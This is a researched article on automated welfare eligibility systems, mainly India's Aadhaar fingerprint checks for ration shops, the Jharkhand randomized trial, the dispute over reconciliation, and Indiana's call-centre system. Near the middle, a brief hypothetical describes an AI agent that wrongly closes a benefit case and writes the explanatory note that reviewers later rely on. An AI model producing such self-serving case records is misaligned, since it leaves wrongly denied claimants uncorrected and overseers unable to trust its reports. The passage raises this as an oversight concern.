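# What automated welfare eligibility failures reveal about overseeing deployed decision systems

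## How an identity check decides who receives benefits

Governments that give out food, wages or cash have to decide who qualifies and then check the identity of the person collecting. Clerks once did both jobs with paper lists. In many countries, software now does much of this work. It compares a name, a number, an income figure or a fingerprint with a stored record, and the result determines whether the person receives the benefit. Indiana, Michigan and Australia have used automation to process applications, flag suspected fraud and calculate debts. India has applied it to food, pensions and public-works wages on a far larger scale, and researchers have studied the Indian programmes most closely.

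The largest of these is the Public Distribution System (PDS), which supplies grain, now free, through about 551,000 ration shops. It covers some 800 million people on 205 million ration cards, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, a digest of a parliamentary report from July 2026. The identity check uses Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India issues to residents and links to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph.

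### One family's ration, step by step

An imaginary family of five lives in a village: a grandmother, her son, his wife and their two children. The son spends half the year on building sites in another state. State officials first have to list the family on a ration card. An ordinary "priority" card entitles each listed person to 5 kg of grain a month, so this family should get 25 kg. If officials overlook the family or never add the younger child, the records won't show the mistake, because they contain no entry for whoever was left out. The law caps the whole list at 813.5 million people, but PRS Legislative Research reports that the states could still add about 7.9 million, so the cap is not what keeps people out, at least nationally.

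Next an official enters each person's Aadhaar number against the card, a step known as seeding. The economist Reetika Khera, in *Aadhaar Failures* (2019), collected cases from several welfare programmes in which this linking went wrong. Sanni Tuti's name was misspelt, so the two databases did not match. Daniel Topo, a migrant worker, was away when the deadline passed. A rat ate Jugli Devi's Aadhaar card and she could not get another. Local staff often could not identify the problem because they did not know what the error codes meant. In the official record, each of these people appears as an entry without a valid number and is therefore treated as a ghost, a household invented to draw extra grain.

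The government reports that 99.8% of cards now carry an Aadhaar number, but this figure covers only the cards still on the list. It rises when an official links a missing number to a card, and also when an official removes that card from the list. States removed 68 million cards between 2013 and 2025.

The next step is authentication. Each month, someone from the family goes to the shop and presses a finger on the dealer's electronic point-of-sale device, which sends the print to the identity authority's servers and receives a yes or no. Any listed member's finger will usually do. But age and manual labour wear fingerprints down, and in 2026 the parliamentary committee was still finding failures among elderly people and labourers, as well as shops with poor network coverage. In our family, the grandmother's prints are faint and the son is away, so the household relies heavily on his wife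 to authenticate.

The rules provide a fallback, such as a code texted to a phone. In 2018, India's Supreme Court accepted the government's assurance that such exceptions were in place, but Khera found that they were rarely visible in practice. If the fingerprint check fails and no fallback follows, the shop's transaction record for the family stays blank that month, just as it would if they had moved away or not wanted the grain. When the network is down, not even a failed attempt reaches the server.

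When a fingerprint matches, the dealer enters a quantity and the device stores the sale. The match proves that a family member was in the shop, but not how much the family received. A dealer can hand over 20 kg and enter 25, and the device will still store a complete, authenticated sale. Khera reports that dealers often use the technology to confuse customers. For example, a dealer might tell a family that only members with seeded numbers count towards the ration.

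The last step is the shop's next grain delivery. Under a 2015 order, a dealer must account for one month's grain before claiming the next month's. Yet in Jharkhand, according to the news site The Wire, the official closing balance of every district was zero every month, although dealers usually had grain left over. A zero balance omits the 25 kg that a refused family never received, so the dealer can sell it. A state can address this through reconciliation, which means cutting the shop's next delivery by the stock that its electronic records show as unsold. But if the dealer has already sold that stock illicitly, the shop starts the month short, and even customers whose fingerprints work may receive less grain. Jharkhand introduced reconciliation while researchers were running a randomized trial there, and households lost grain.

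### Five steps at 98 percent

None of these failures has to be common for the total to be large. A 2016 statement on Jharkhand's Ranchi district, which South Asia Citizens Wire published, listed five fragile technologies that all have to work at the same moment: the device, the internet, the biometrics, the remote servers and the mobile network. Seeding must also have gone right beforehand. Suppose that each of the five works 98% of the time and that they fail independently of one another. The share of people who get through is

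0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904

or about 90%. Nearly one family in ten goes home without grain, although an engineer responsible for any single part could fairly report 98% reliability. To let 99% of people through, each part would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

The 98% is made up, and real failure rates vary a lot from place to place, but the result is not wildly off. Khera cites a 2018 press report in which the identity authority put failures at 12% of authentications for government services. That figure counts attempts rather than people, and someone who fails once may succeed on a second try. *Aadhaar, biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*, from the Indian research organisation r.i.c.e., calls the failure rates considerable even in Ranchi, where conditions for the technology were relatively good.

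The weaker assumption is that failures strike at random each month. If they did, a 90% monthly success rate would mean that only about 30% of families collected their ration in all twelve months of a year, but hardly any would go without for long. At the other extreme, the same tenth of families fails every time, because their fingerprints are worn or their village has no signal, and gets nothing all year. The monthly success rate is 90% in both cases, so an official who watches only that rate cannot tell whether many families occasionally miss a ration or a small group is going hungry.

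### Two kinds of error

An exclusion error, or wrongful denial, occurs when an eligible person does not get the benefit. An inclusion error occurs when the benefit goes to somebody who is ineligible or does not exist. Tightening a check usually reduces inclusion errors but increases exclusion errors. For example, a fingerprint reader scores how similar two prints are, and somebody has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. Raising that minimum stops more impostors but also rejects more people with worn fingers. Requiring an extra document has much the same effect, because it blocks some honest people along with some cheats.

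How bad the trade is depends on how many ineligible people are on the list. The parliamentary committee counted 29.1 million "suspect" beneficiaries, made up of inactive cards, duplicates, people recorded as dead and people supposedly over 100. Even if all of them were ineligible, they would be under 4% of the list. A check that caught them all but wrongly failed 4% of everybody else would shut out more eligible people than ineligible ones.

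The trade-off does not always hold, because it comes from applying a stricter standard to the same evidence. Better evidence can reduce both errors, and a good fallback can let honest people receive their benefits after a strict check turns them away. Leakage (the gap between the value the government sends out and the value people receive) can also sometimes be reduced without a check on the customer. Allu, Deo and Devalkar (2018), in *Alternatives to Aadhaar-based Biometrics in the Public Distribution System*, credit the switch from paper to digital ration cards with reducing leakage in Bihar, West Bengal, Chhattisgarh and Odisha. They also describe a chip card in Chhattisgarh and coupons in Gujarat as reasonably successful methods that Aadhaar replaced.

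Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, studied biometric smartcards for wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, where the order of the rollout was randomized across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. The cards made wage payments faster and less corrupt without reducing access to the programmes. Access may have held up partly because the state had not fully implemented the cards, so people who failed the check could still be paid the old way.

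### A check every month and a check every five years

Authentication at the shop tests whether someone from the household is present. India has added a second check, e-KYC ("know your customer"), which tests whether each person on the list is real and correctly recorded. The beneficiary passes a biometric check, and then the personal details held under Aadhaar have to match those on the ration card, according to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution's *E-KYC Process* (2024), a written answer to Parliament. Since July 2025, households have had to repeat this every five years, according to SCC Online's *Mandatory e-KYC for Ration cards every 5 Years* (2025).

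The two checks put different people at risk. At the shop, only one family member's fingerprint has to match for the whole family to get its grain. For e-KYC every listed member has to pass, and Free Press Journal's *Ration Card Holders Must Complete eKYC* warns that failure can lead to cancellation of the card. A grandmother with faint prints and a son on a distant building site could both rely on his wife at the shop, but each must pass e-KYC themselves. A family that fails authentication at the shop loses a month's grain and can try again, while a failed e-KYC can take a person off the list.

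Repeated fingerprint failures can also cause a family's card to be flagged as unused. The 2025 rules tell states to temporarily disable any card that has gone unused for six months, then carry out a field visit and e-KYC within three months. If a family's fingerprints have failed since January, its card is recorded as unused by July. The field visit is supposed to distinguish such families from ghost beneficiaries, so they depend on the visit taking place.

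The e-KYC drive is far from finished. Telangana moved its deadline to the end of August (Deccan Chronicle, *Telangana Extends Ration e-KYC Deadline to August 31*, 2026), and Kerala was asking for more time in October (Hindustan Times, *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC*, 2026). In Punjab, nearly 2.1 million of 15.2 million beneficiaries (about 14%) had not completed e-KYC by December 2025, according to the ministry's *Aadhaar Based e-KYC* (2025). The count does not show how many of them are dead, absent, fictitious or unable to pass.

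The government's argument for all this is reasonable. Grain that goes to a duplicate card or a dead person's card does not reach a poor family. In a written answer in the upper house of Parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025), the government gave leakage and the diversion of grain as its reasons for digitising the system. The law also caps the number of people on the list, so removing a false entry through e-KYC makes space for someone in need. The ministry says that the process excludes only ineligible people, and that it has advised states to verify each flagged case, including through field checks, before deleting anyone.

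Critics answer that the checks burden honest people and do little to stop the main kinds of theft, since a dealer can hand out less than the full ration without using a false identity. Khera calls the result "pain without gain" and blames a centralised technology that depends on unaccountable local offices. With other activists, she documented 42 hunger-related deaths since 2017 that they attribute to compulsory Aadhaar. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* similarly criticises e-KYC, linking deletions to failed checks and technical glitches. Khera's evidence is mostly individual cases, which establish that each kind of failure happens but not how often.

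### Noticing errors and correcting them

Overseeing a system like this requires someone to notice when an eligible person is refused and someone to correct the error, ideally including what the person lost in the meantime. Errors that are noticed are not always fully corrected. Khera describes pensioners, among them Bhoja Mahto, whose pensions were wrongly stopped and later restored, but who received no arrears.

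Officials often fail to notice wrongful denials, which go undetected if they are neither recorded as errors nor reported in complaints. On 4 December 2024 a member of Parliament asked how many ration cards each state had cancelled since e-KYC began, and why. The ministry's reply, *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to e-KYC* (2024), stated that the central department held no data on cancellations due to e-KYC and that no state had told it of genuine cardholders losing out. The same day, the ministry told another member that e-KYC "does not lead to any marginalization". That may be true, but the department had no figures to check it. According to Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude*, the identity authority has responded similarly, meeting reports of exclusion with blanket denial and no official data on the ground that it only provides a platform.

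A fingerprint check is simple, and most of what happens at a ration shop involves no artificial intelligence, but the PDS is about to use more of it. A Press Information Bureau *Cabinet briefing* (2026) announced an "AI-driven" register of beneficiaries called NIRMAL and an AI complaints platform called ASHA, built to handle up to 300,000 interactions a day. AI would then help both to maintain the list of beneficiaries and to receive complaints from people dropped from it.

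Benefit offices elsewhere could go further and use AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and act in other systems. An agent might request a document, read the reply and close the case. Like the device in the ration shop, it would quickly make far more decisions than a supervisor can review one by one, and supervisors would judge it largely by records it helps to create. When a fingerprint check fails, the shop's record is blank, but an agent that misreads a letter and closes a case can also write the note explaining the closure. A reviewer who opens the file later may have little other evidence.

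## A randomized trial of fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration shops

Khera's cases show that an identity check can cut off an eligible family. Working out how many families the checks cut off is harder, because India's ration shops were turning people away long before they had fingerprint readers, and some families who go without rations today would have gone without under the old system too. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, avoided this problem because the state government of Jharkhand agreed to introduce the readers in a random order.

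Jharkhand, in eastern India, was a hard place to try fingerprint checks. It ranked 17th of 19 major states on an index of government performance and last for rural phone connections. Under the old system, anybody listed on a ration card could take it to the family's assigned shop. Neighbours sometimes collected rations for each other, dealers sometimes held on to the cards, and hardly anyone audited the paper ledgers.

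In August 2016 the state began distributing point-of-sale devices. In 81% of shops they worked online and listed only the family members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the ration card. After three failed fingerprints, the customer could ask for a code by text message. In another 15% of shops the devices worked offline, storing the print to upload later without checking it on the spot. The remaining 4% switched between the two modes depending on the signal.

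### Measuring missing grain

The researchers excluded seven of Jharkhand's 24 districts, where the state had already started or was trying out a different reform, and randomly chose ten of the other 17. These contain 132 sub-districts, or "blocks", of about 96,000 people each. The researchers sorted similar blocks into groups of three and randomly picked two from each group to get the devices first. In the end, 87 blocks got them early and 45 waited until April and May 2017. Because the researchers picked the blocks at random, a difference between the two groups in early 2017 should reflect the devices rather than existing differences between the blocks.

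Government records show how much grain each shop received, but not how much households received. So the researchers also drew ten households from the official list at each of 396 shops. They reached 3,840 of these 3,960 households at least once over four rounds of surveys, and asked what each had bought month by month. They did not rely on ration card entries, because dealers can write anything there. To calculate leakage, they valued the goods at the market price minus the ration price.

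If surveyors could not find a household, they searched every hamlet of the village, came back another day, and asked local leaders. They recorded it as a ghost only when two neighbours confirmed that no such household existed.

In the blocks still waiting for fingerprint checks, the average household was entitled to goods worth 595 rupees a month under the old system. The state sent 579 rupees' worth and the household received 463, so about 20% went missing. Most of this loss came from the 15% of households that received nothing in a given month, while the others received about 94% of what they were due. At most 3% of the listed households were ghosts (the surveyors confirmed half of these and could not confirm or rule out the rest). Among the real households that never collected, only about 1% said they had not needed the ration.

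These numbers limited what a fingerprint reader could achieve. A later review, *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022), separates identity fraud, where someone draws a benefit in a false name, from quantity fraud, where a real person gets less than the full amount. A fingerprint check can stop a dealer from drawing grain for a ghost, but Jharkhand had few ghosts. It cannot stop a dealer from giving a real customer too little grain. It could stop a dealer from keeping all the grain meant for a real family, but only if the state sent the shop less grain when nobody from that family authenticated. At first, the state kept sending every shop its full allotment.

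### Fingerprint checks without smaller deliveries

By early 2017, 91% of households in the early blocks said their shop was using the device, compared with 6% in the waiting blocks. The estimated effect on leakage was a small increase, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.7% of the value sent to a rise of 6.6%. The average household received about as much as before, and two standard measures of diet did not detectably change.

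The devices raised the monthly cost of collecting the ration, counting time and bus fares, by 7 rupees per household, or 17%, from the equivalent of 41 rupees in the waiting blocks. Failed trips doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month. Families were also less free to send whoever could best be spared from work.

The share of households that received nothing in a month rose by 2.4 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise. If the devices had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large somewhat less than one time in ten. The standard error implies a 95% interval from just below zero to about 5 points. The researchers estimated the number of people affected by applying the 2.4-point increase to the 6.25 million beneficiaries in the early blocks, which gives 150,000, and then to seven similar districts outside the trial, which brings the total to about 296,000.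 Given the same interval, the true total could be close to zero or more than twice as high.

The harm is much clearer among households that were not ready for the check. About 23% had no Aadhaar number linked to their card at baseline, before the devices arrived. These "unseeded" households were poorer and less educated than the rest. The devices raised their chance of receiving nothing by 10 points, an effect far too large to put down to chance, and cost them 49 rupees a month on average. A 10-point rise among 23% of households works out at 2.3 points across everybody, which is nearly the whole of the average effect. (The estimate for seeded households was also a rise of 2.3 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so a few of them may have lost out as well.)

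Even 10 points is an average over people in very different positions, because the state was still linking numbers while the devices went out. In the early blocks, 23.5% of cards were unseeded in May 2016 and only 5.5% in October. So about a quarter of the households that had been unseeded in May were probably still unseeded in the autumn:

5.5 ÷ 23.5 = 0.234

If the whole loss fell on that quarter, their chance of receiving nothing rose by about 10 ÷ 0.234, or 43 percentage points. This estimate is rough, but it fits how the device worked. An official who looked only at the average ration would have seen no change.

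Network problems mattered less than many people had feared. Effects on the value received were no worse where the phone signal was weak or where devices had to work online. This may be partly because many shops with a poor signal had offline devices, which let a customer through without an immediate check. A failed print or a dropped connection seems mostly to have meant another trip for a family, whereas a missing link in the database could leave it without its ration. Gaps in the database seeding, which officials were meant to finish beforehand, did more damage in this trial than failures in the other parts needed at the shop.

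The text-message fallback could not help households with no linked Aadhaar numbers. The code was available only after three failed fingerprint scans, and these households had nobody to select on an online device, so they could not attempt a scan. Other households needed a phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record to receive the code, and the 2022 review notes that few ration customers had one. Dealers could not override the device by hand.

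In the early blocks, 45% of households strongly agreed that they preferred the new system to the old one, and 44% strongly disagreed. More than half of those who preferred the new system thought it made the dealer less likely to cheat. Among those who preferred the old one, 43% missed being able to send anyone to collect their rations.

### Reconciliation

In July 2017 the state started to use the devices' records to cut deliveries of rice and wheat. The formula for each shop was

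delivery = what customers can claim − what the shop should still have in stock

with a minimum of zero. Customers could claim this month's ration plus anything they had left uncollected the month before.

Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of a dealer who receives 100 sacks a month and hands out 85. After eight months, the records show 8 × 15 = 120 sacks in the shop, so the state sends nothing in the first month of reconciliation. If the 120 sacks are there, the dealer hands out 85 and has 35 left. The state sends 65 the next month and 85 every month after that. No customer loses anything, and the state saves 15 sacks a month. But if the dealer has been selling the spare 15 sacks each month, the shop is empty in the first month of reconciliation and its customers get nothing.

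The average Jharkhand ration shop in the early blocks should have held 7,715 kg of undistributed grain, roughly a month's supply. Shops in the blocks that started later had used the devices for only about two months and should have held 3,346 kg.

Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the researchers could not compare places with and without it. They compared each area with its own trend from January to June. As a check, they used sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. The table shows the estimated change in the blocks that got devices early, in rupees per ration card per month. The monthly figures come from a straight line the researchers fitted through the four months.

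| 2017 | Value sent by the state | Value received by households | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | −182 | −62 | −121 |
| August | −118 | −49 | −70 |
| September | −54 | −36 | −19 |
| October | +10 | −23 | +32 |
| Four-month average | −86 | −42 | −44 |

In July the state sent 37% less than usual, and households bore about a third of the cut. By October deliveries were at or slightly above normal, but households were still getting less than before. In the blocks that got the fingerprint checks later, where recorded stocks were smaller, the July cut was 19% and households bore 22% of it.

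The share of households receiving no rice or wheat in July rose by 13 percentage points in the early blocks and 4.3 in the others. The researchers estimate from this that an additional 1.7 million people went without rations that month. They assume that the districts outside the trial got their devices early. If those districts got them late, the estimate falls to 1.2 million.

The state only weakly enforced its policy of deducting recorded stock from deliveries, and stricter enforcement would have been worse for customers. For every extra 100 kg in a shop's recorded stock, the state reduced the next delivery by only 3 to 7 kg, though its formula called for the full 100. Recorded stocks also shrank faster than sales could explain. By September the average was slightly below zero, which would imply that dealers had handed out grain they never received. Dealers reportedly pressed for exemptions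 and often got them. In November the state suspended the policy.

### Signing for grain that never came

The researchers matched their survey to the transaction records and found that households had systematically received less grain than was recorded under their own fingerprints. Customers had a reason to go along with this. Suppose a dealer offers a family of five 20 kg instead of 25. If the wife insists on recording 20, the records will show 5 kg still in the shop, and the state will send 5 kg less next month. If she lets the dealer enter 25, the shop will get its full delivery and there will be more grain to argue over. The state's only penalty for a dishonest dealer was to send less grain, which also hurt the customers.

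In principle, the fingerprint check also gives her something to bargain with, because the dealer can no longer claim the grain without her. Whether she or the dealer gains depends on local power, such as whether a village leader would take her complaint seriously.

### Did leakage really fall?

The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi challenged this account in September 2020. They did not dispute the finding on fingerprint checks alone, which matched their own earlier village survey, but they objected to the claim, repeated in newspaper articles and on Twitter, that the trial had shown a reduction in leakage. That finding came from reconciliation, which the trial had not randomized and which collapsed within four months. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar replied in October that they were equally confident in both results, but conceded that they should have told general readers which one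 was experimental.

The evidence that reconciliation caused the July drop is good. Deliveries of rice and wheat fell sharply in the month the policy began, while deliveries of the other goods did not. The drop was larger in the blocks where dealers had more stock on their books, and random assignment determined which blocks those were. Before July, dealers in the early blocks expected the going bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%, which suggests that they expected their profits from diverted grain to end, but only about a third of dealers answered that question. The researchers also specified their analysis of reconciliation before they received the delivery records, though after the surveys were over.

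But Drèze and colleagues have a better objection, which is that the drop in leakage included a temporary recovery of past leakage. The researchers measured leakage each month as the grain the state sent minus the grain dealers handed out. Suppose a dealer who usually gets 100 sacks and hands out 80 gets only 60 in July, and hands out 70 by taking 10 from old stock. Measured leakage falls from 20 sacks to −10, even though customers get less grain and the dealer can't hand out those 10 sacks again. The table above supports this objection, since leakage was above its earlier trend by October. Weaker enforcement could also explain that rebound, so the four months cannot show what a lasting policy would have done.

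### Why the two sides quote different percentages

Muralidharan and colleagues usually cite the July estimate, in which households bore 34% of the cut in deliveries. Drèze and colleagues cite 49%, the average for July to October. Both figures come from the same set of estimates for the early blocks. Successive versions of the paper caused some of the confusion. According to Drèze and colleagues, the February 2020 version wrongly stated that the burden over the whole period fell mainly on dealers. The April version corrected this, but the researchers' later article for general readers still used the old figures.

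In their reply, Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the July figure is a better guide to a lasting policy because the state followed its own rules most closely that month. That is reasonable, but July was also when dealers had the most old grain left to hand out. The four-month figure is the right measure of what the episode did to households.

The headcounts vary for similar reasons. Drèze and colleagues quote 1.6 million people without rations in July, counting only areas that got devices early. Adding about 120,000 people in the other blocks gives 1.7 million. In the journal version of *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) report a broader total of 1.5 to 2 million people who lost access at some point during the reforms, combining 0.3 million from the fingerprint checks with 1.2 to 1.7 million from reconciliation.

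### Starting from a clean slate

The state could have forgiven dealers for the missing stock and held them responsible only for new grain. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that this would have cut leakage by 77% without hurting households. If they are right, most of the harm came from the decision to hold dealers responsible for stock that was already missing.

Nobody tried this, so the estimate extends a trend beyond the cases observed. A crude version uses only the two groups' averages. Households lost 20 rupees in July at shops with 3,346 kg on the books, and 62 rupees at shops with 7,715 kg. That is 42 rupees for an extra 4,369 kg, or about 9.6 rupees per 1,000 kg. Extending the same line from 3,346 kg down to zero adds 32 rupees, which turns the loss of 20 into a gain of 12. The researchers' fuller model gives a gain of 7, with a 95% interval of roughly −18 to +33, so a modest loss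 is also possible.

Drèze and colleagues call the exercise speculative and doubt its statistical method. The reply is that chance decided which shops had large recorded stocks, as textbooks recommend. But random assignment only guarantees that the two groups of blocks started out alike. The method also assumes that getting the devices early affected July results only through those recorded stocks. Dealers in the early blocks also had nine more months to learn how to manipulate the device. If that practice made July worse for their customers, the line is too steep and the method underestimates the harm that would have occurred with a clean slate. The size of the saving is also uncertain, since the estimated fall in leakage is about 35 rupees using the crude line and 66 using the full model.

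Resetting dealers' opening balances also wouldn't help everyone. Drèze and colleagues describe Olasi, an imagined widow whose rough fingerprints the scanner can't read. Before reconciliation, her dealer could give her rice anyway, because the next delivery would arrive in full. Afterwards, any rice he gives her without a match leaves him short, whatever his opening balance was. She needs a fallback that lets the dealer record her rice as distributed.

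The trial gives good reason to think that charging dealers for months of old stock made things much worse, but it does not establish that monthly reconciliation is harmless.

### Andhra Pradesh went slowly and kept paying people

The same researchers had earlier run a trial of smartcards for wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, and found less leakage and no loss of access. Muralidharan and colleagues calculated that the time workers on the rural jobs programme saved in collecting their wages was by itself worth as much as the cards cost. Of those surveyed there, 93% had a favourable opinion of the cards.

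Both states used fingerprints, and both had paying agents who could steal. One big difference was how they treated people who couldn't pass the check. In Andhra Pradesh, a paying agent could take a fingerprint on paper, or a trusted local official could vouch for the person. Two years into the rollout there, fewer than half of payments used the biometric check, and the rest were still made by hand. Jharkhand moved over 90% of households onto the devices within about six months.

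The states also had different goals. Andhra Pradesh wanted to make payments easier for recipients and passed the savings from reduced fraud on to them, while Jharkhand mainly wanted to spend less. In their reply to Drèze and colleagues, the researchers attribute the contrast between the states more to these priorities than to the technology. Drèze and colleagues favour smartcards over Aadhaar because smartcards are simpler and more reliable, and point out that reconciliation needs complete sales records but not an online fingerprint check. The researchers agree about reconciliation, but places with a weak signal saw no extra harm, which is evidence against blaming the network for what happened in Jharkhand.

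The comparison cannot isolate the effect of fallbacks or of speed, because the order of the rollout was randomized within each state, but which state had overrides was not. The programmes also differed, since one paid cash and the other handed out grain. Much of the stolen money in Andhra Pradesh had gone to nonexistent beneficiaries and to people who had done no work, which is the kind of fraud an identity check is good at stopping. A closer comparison comes from Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh, where ration shops also used Aadhaar. Arshi Aadil and colleagues found few reports of exclusion there in 2019 and credited the several ways of overriding a failed check, though they studied only one district and had no control group. Together with the losses among Jharkhand's unseeded households, their finding makes a working override look like the cheapest protection available, and a state can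 have one ready before the first device arrives.

The 2022 review adds that a state should first find out what kind of fraud it has. If the problem is ghost beneficiaries, linking each card once or re-checking the list every few years may be enough. A check at every purchase makes more sense if people can collect their ration at any shop in the country, because the system then has to track what they have already taken elsewhere.

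### What surveyors at the door could and couldn't find

Jharkhand's officials often wrongly presented the fall in deliveries as proof of less theft. In Andhra Pradesh, unchanged spending could easily have been mistaken for a lack of improvement, even though more of the money was reaching the right people. Researchers could distinguish these situations only by surveying households and matching the answers to the delivery records. The surveyors visited families drawn at random from the list, including those who had not complained or did not appear in a shop's records, so they could count undetected errors.

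The researchers could not count people who had never been on the list. They also could not identify which of the families without grain would have received it under the old system, so nobody can use the trial's estimate of how many more people went without to decide whom to repay. The sample of 3,840 households was also too small to detect very rare and very serious harm. Even a real increase in deaths from hunger would almost certainly not show up.

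The first version of the paper appeared in February 2020, three years after families lost their rations in early 2017. By May 2018 nearly every card still on the list had a linked number, so the 2.4-point estimate describes a past transition, not the risk that families face now. The comparison ended once the waiting blocks got their devices. The surveys had also stopped by the time the state brought reconciliation back in August 2018, so the researchers could no longer tell how many families were getting no rations.

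## Who loses benefits, according to household surveys and linked records

In the Jharkhand trial, most of the harm from fingerprint checks fell on households with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card. Such a household might be a widow living alone or a large family whose number a clerk mistyped, and their chances of fixing the problem would be very different. Researchers have learned more about who loses benefits by interviewing people in villages and by linking welfare records to tax records, which show how poor people were before they lost their benefits. The most detailed work using linked records comes from Indiana.

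### A survey of 890 households

In June 2017, soon after the last blocks in the trial got their devices, Drèze and colleagues surveyed 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages across eight districts of Jharkhand. By then fingerprint checks were compulsory in about 80% of the state's ration shops, according to Drèze's Indian Express column *Aadhaar or else* (2017).

Published accounts disagree about how many households went without grain. The Wire put the share at 10–15%. Ideas for India put it as high as 20% where shops required a fingerprint for every sale. *Arresting the threat to food security from the “aadhar” onslaught* (Sundarraman, 2017) gave 36% for 18 villages with biometric checks and 14% for areas with offline devices, apparently from the same survey. Drèze's own column mentions failure rates of "perhaps 10 to 20 per cent", based on official statistics and surveys.

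Some of this spread may come from counting different things. The share of households that received no rations will be lower among all households than among those using online shops, and more families miss a ration at least once over several months than in any one month. The trial's figures imply that about 17% of households in places with the devices received nothing in a given month. By this rough comparison, 20% at online shops is plausible, but 36% is hard to believe as a monthly figure.

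The same comparison suggests that the devices did not cause most of the 20%. If 15% of households would have gone without anyway, as in the trial's waiting blocks, the checks account for about 5 points. The gap between online and offline shops doesn't isolate the effect of the checks either, because offline devices tended to go to places with a poor signal, which probably differed in other ways. The Wire reported that offline shops also turned away people who had no Aadhaar.

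Drèze and colleagues concede that their sample was not very large. If about 500 of the households lived in the 18 villages with biometric checks, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, assuming that each household's experience was independent of its neighbours'. But neighbours share a dealer and a phone signal, and even a modest correlation between their experiences (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) would widen the margin to about 7 points. The estimate would still show that many families were going without, but not whether the share was nearer 15% or 25%.

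### Widows, elderly people and labourers

Drèze and colleagues found that the checks were hardest on widows, elderly people and manual workers. Sundarraman singles out widows living alone and elderly couples, and The Wire adds people with disabilities.

Worn fingerprints explain part of this pattern. Household size probably explains a good deal more, because any listed member can authenticate for the whole family. Suppose that each adult has a one-in-five chance of failing the check all month, independently of everyone else. A household goes without only if all its adults fail:

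- one adult: 0.2 = 20%
- two adults: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%
- three adults: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Someone living alone is then 25 times as likely to go without as a family with three adults, even though everyone's fingerprints are equally good. An elderly couple will go without more than 4% of the time, because age wears down both partners' fingerprints. If each partner fails half the time, the couple goes without a quarter of the time.

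Other people have trouble before they reach the shop. The Quint published cases that Drèze and the other survey authors collected in Jharkhand in 2017. One woman could not walk to an Aadhaar enrolment booth, and one man could not get a number because he had no other proof of identity. In Khunti district, officials stopped paying pensions in October 2016 to people who had failed to link their numbers. Khera (2019) accepts that only a tiny fraction of people now lack an Aadhaar number, but argues that these can be the people who most need help. Even a tiny fraction can be many people, because 1% of those the PDS covers would be about 8 million.

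A family can also lose part of its ration because of a missing link. In late September 2019, shops in part of the eastern state of Odisha handed out two months' rice at once to households with linked cards. For its report *Aadhaar Induced Exlusion in Odisha* (2019), the informal food-rights network Odisha Khadya Adhikar Abhijan visited 348 households in 82 villages where some or all of the family had been refused rations. At the standard 5 kg per person a month, a family would have lost 10 kg for each member refused. The network visited only affected households, so its survey can't be used to estimate the rate of exclusion. It does show that the problem was not confined to Jharkhand or to the first years of the fingerprint checks.

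### Extra trips and smaller rations

Families that eventually get their grain can still lose money when checks fail. The trial found a small average cost, but that average includes many households that had no trouble. Business Standard's *PDS focus should be on people, not fingerprints* describes a hawker who loses a day's wage to collect rations and often has to make three trips for one month's supply. If each trip takes a working day, the hawker loses three days' pay to collect free or subsidised grain.

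Relatives lose time too. The Wire's *Digital exclusion poor elderly face the brunt of Aadhaar based authentication errors* describes Bonjh Hembrom, an 88-year-old farmer in Jharkhand who walks with difficulty and asked his son to take him to the shop. Hembrom's fingerprints failed several times. A survey that asked only about the cardholder's time would miss the son's. Drèze adds that many poor people depend on middlemen to link their Aadhaar numbers, and that the middlemen charge at every step.

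These losses add to what dealers were already taking. In the June 2017 survey, dealers kept back about 7% of the average ration both before and after the fingerprint checks. A family due 25 kg would lose about 1.75 kg a month. If a dealer takes 7% from each of 100 families, they lose seven rations in total. They lose the same amount if a check wrongly turns away seven of them, but those seven families get nothing from the shop that month. If the dealer sold the grain, leakage would be the same in both cases.

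Families can usually report how much grain they took home, but they may be wrong about why it was less than they were due. Drèze judged from 25 testimonies in the village of Beltoli that the dealer could hand out 60% of the proper amount, while recording all of it, by telling families that only members linked to Aadhaar counted. If a surveyor had asked these families why their ration had shrunk, they could have sincerely blamed an Aadhaar rule that didn't exist. Drèze and colleagues also report that officials cancelled unlinked cards without telling the families, so a family might blame the dealer for something the state had done.

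### Indiana replaces caseworkers with call centres

Surveys like these cover one point in time and rely on people's memory. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, tracked nearly 3 million people in Indiana month by month, using state benefit records linked to federal tax data.

In December 2006, Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run food assistance (SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (TANF) and health coverage (Medicaid). Until then, each family had a local caseworker who met them in person and guided them through the forms. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone, and staff picked up tasks from a computerised queue, so applicants spoke to a different person every time they called. The state still made the final decision on eligibility.

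Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and one missing document could be enough for a denial. The notices did not specify what was wrong. Clients also had to resubmit papers that the state held only as hard copies, and the call centres fell far behind. One woman lost her benefits after missing a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had phoned to explain. Software did not make all of these errors, and the study cannot separate its effects from those of the stricter rules and overwhelmed phone lines that came with it.

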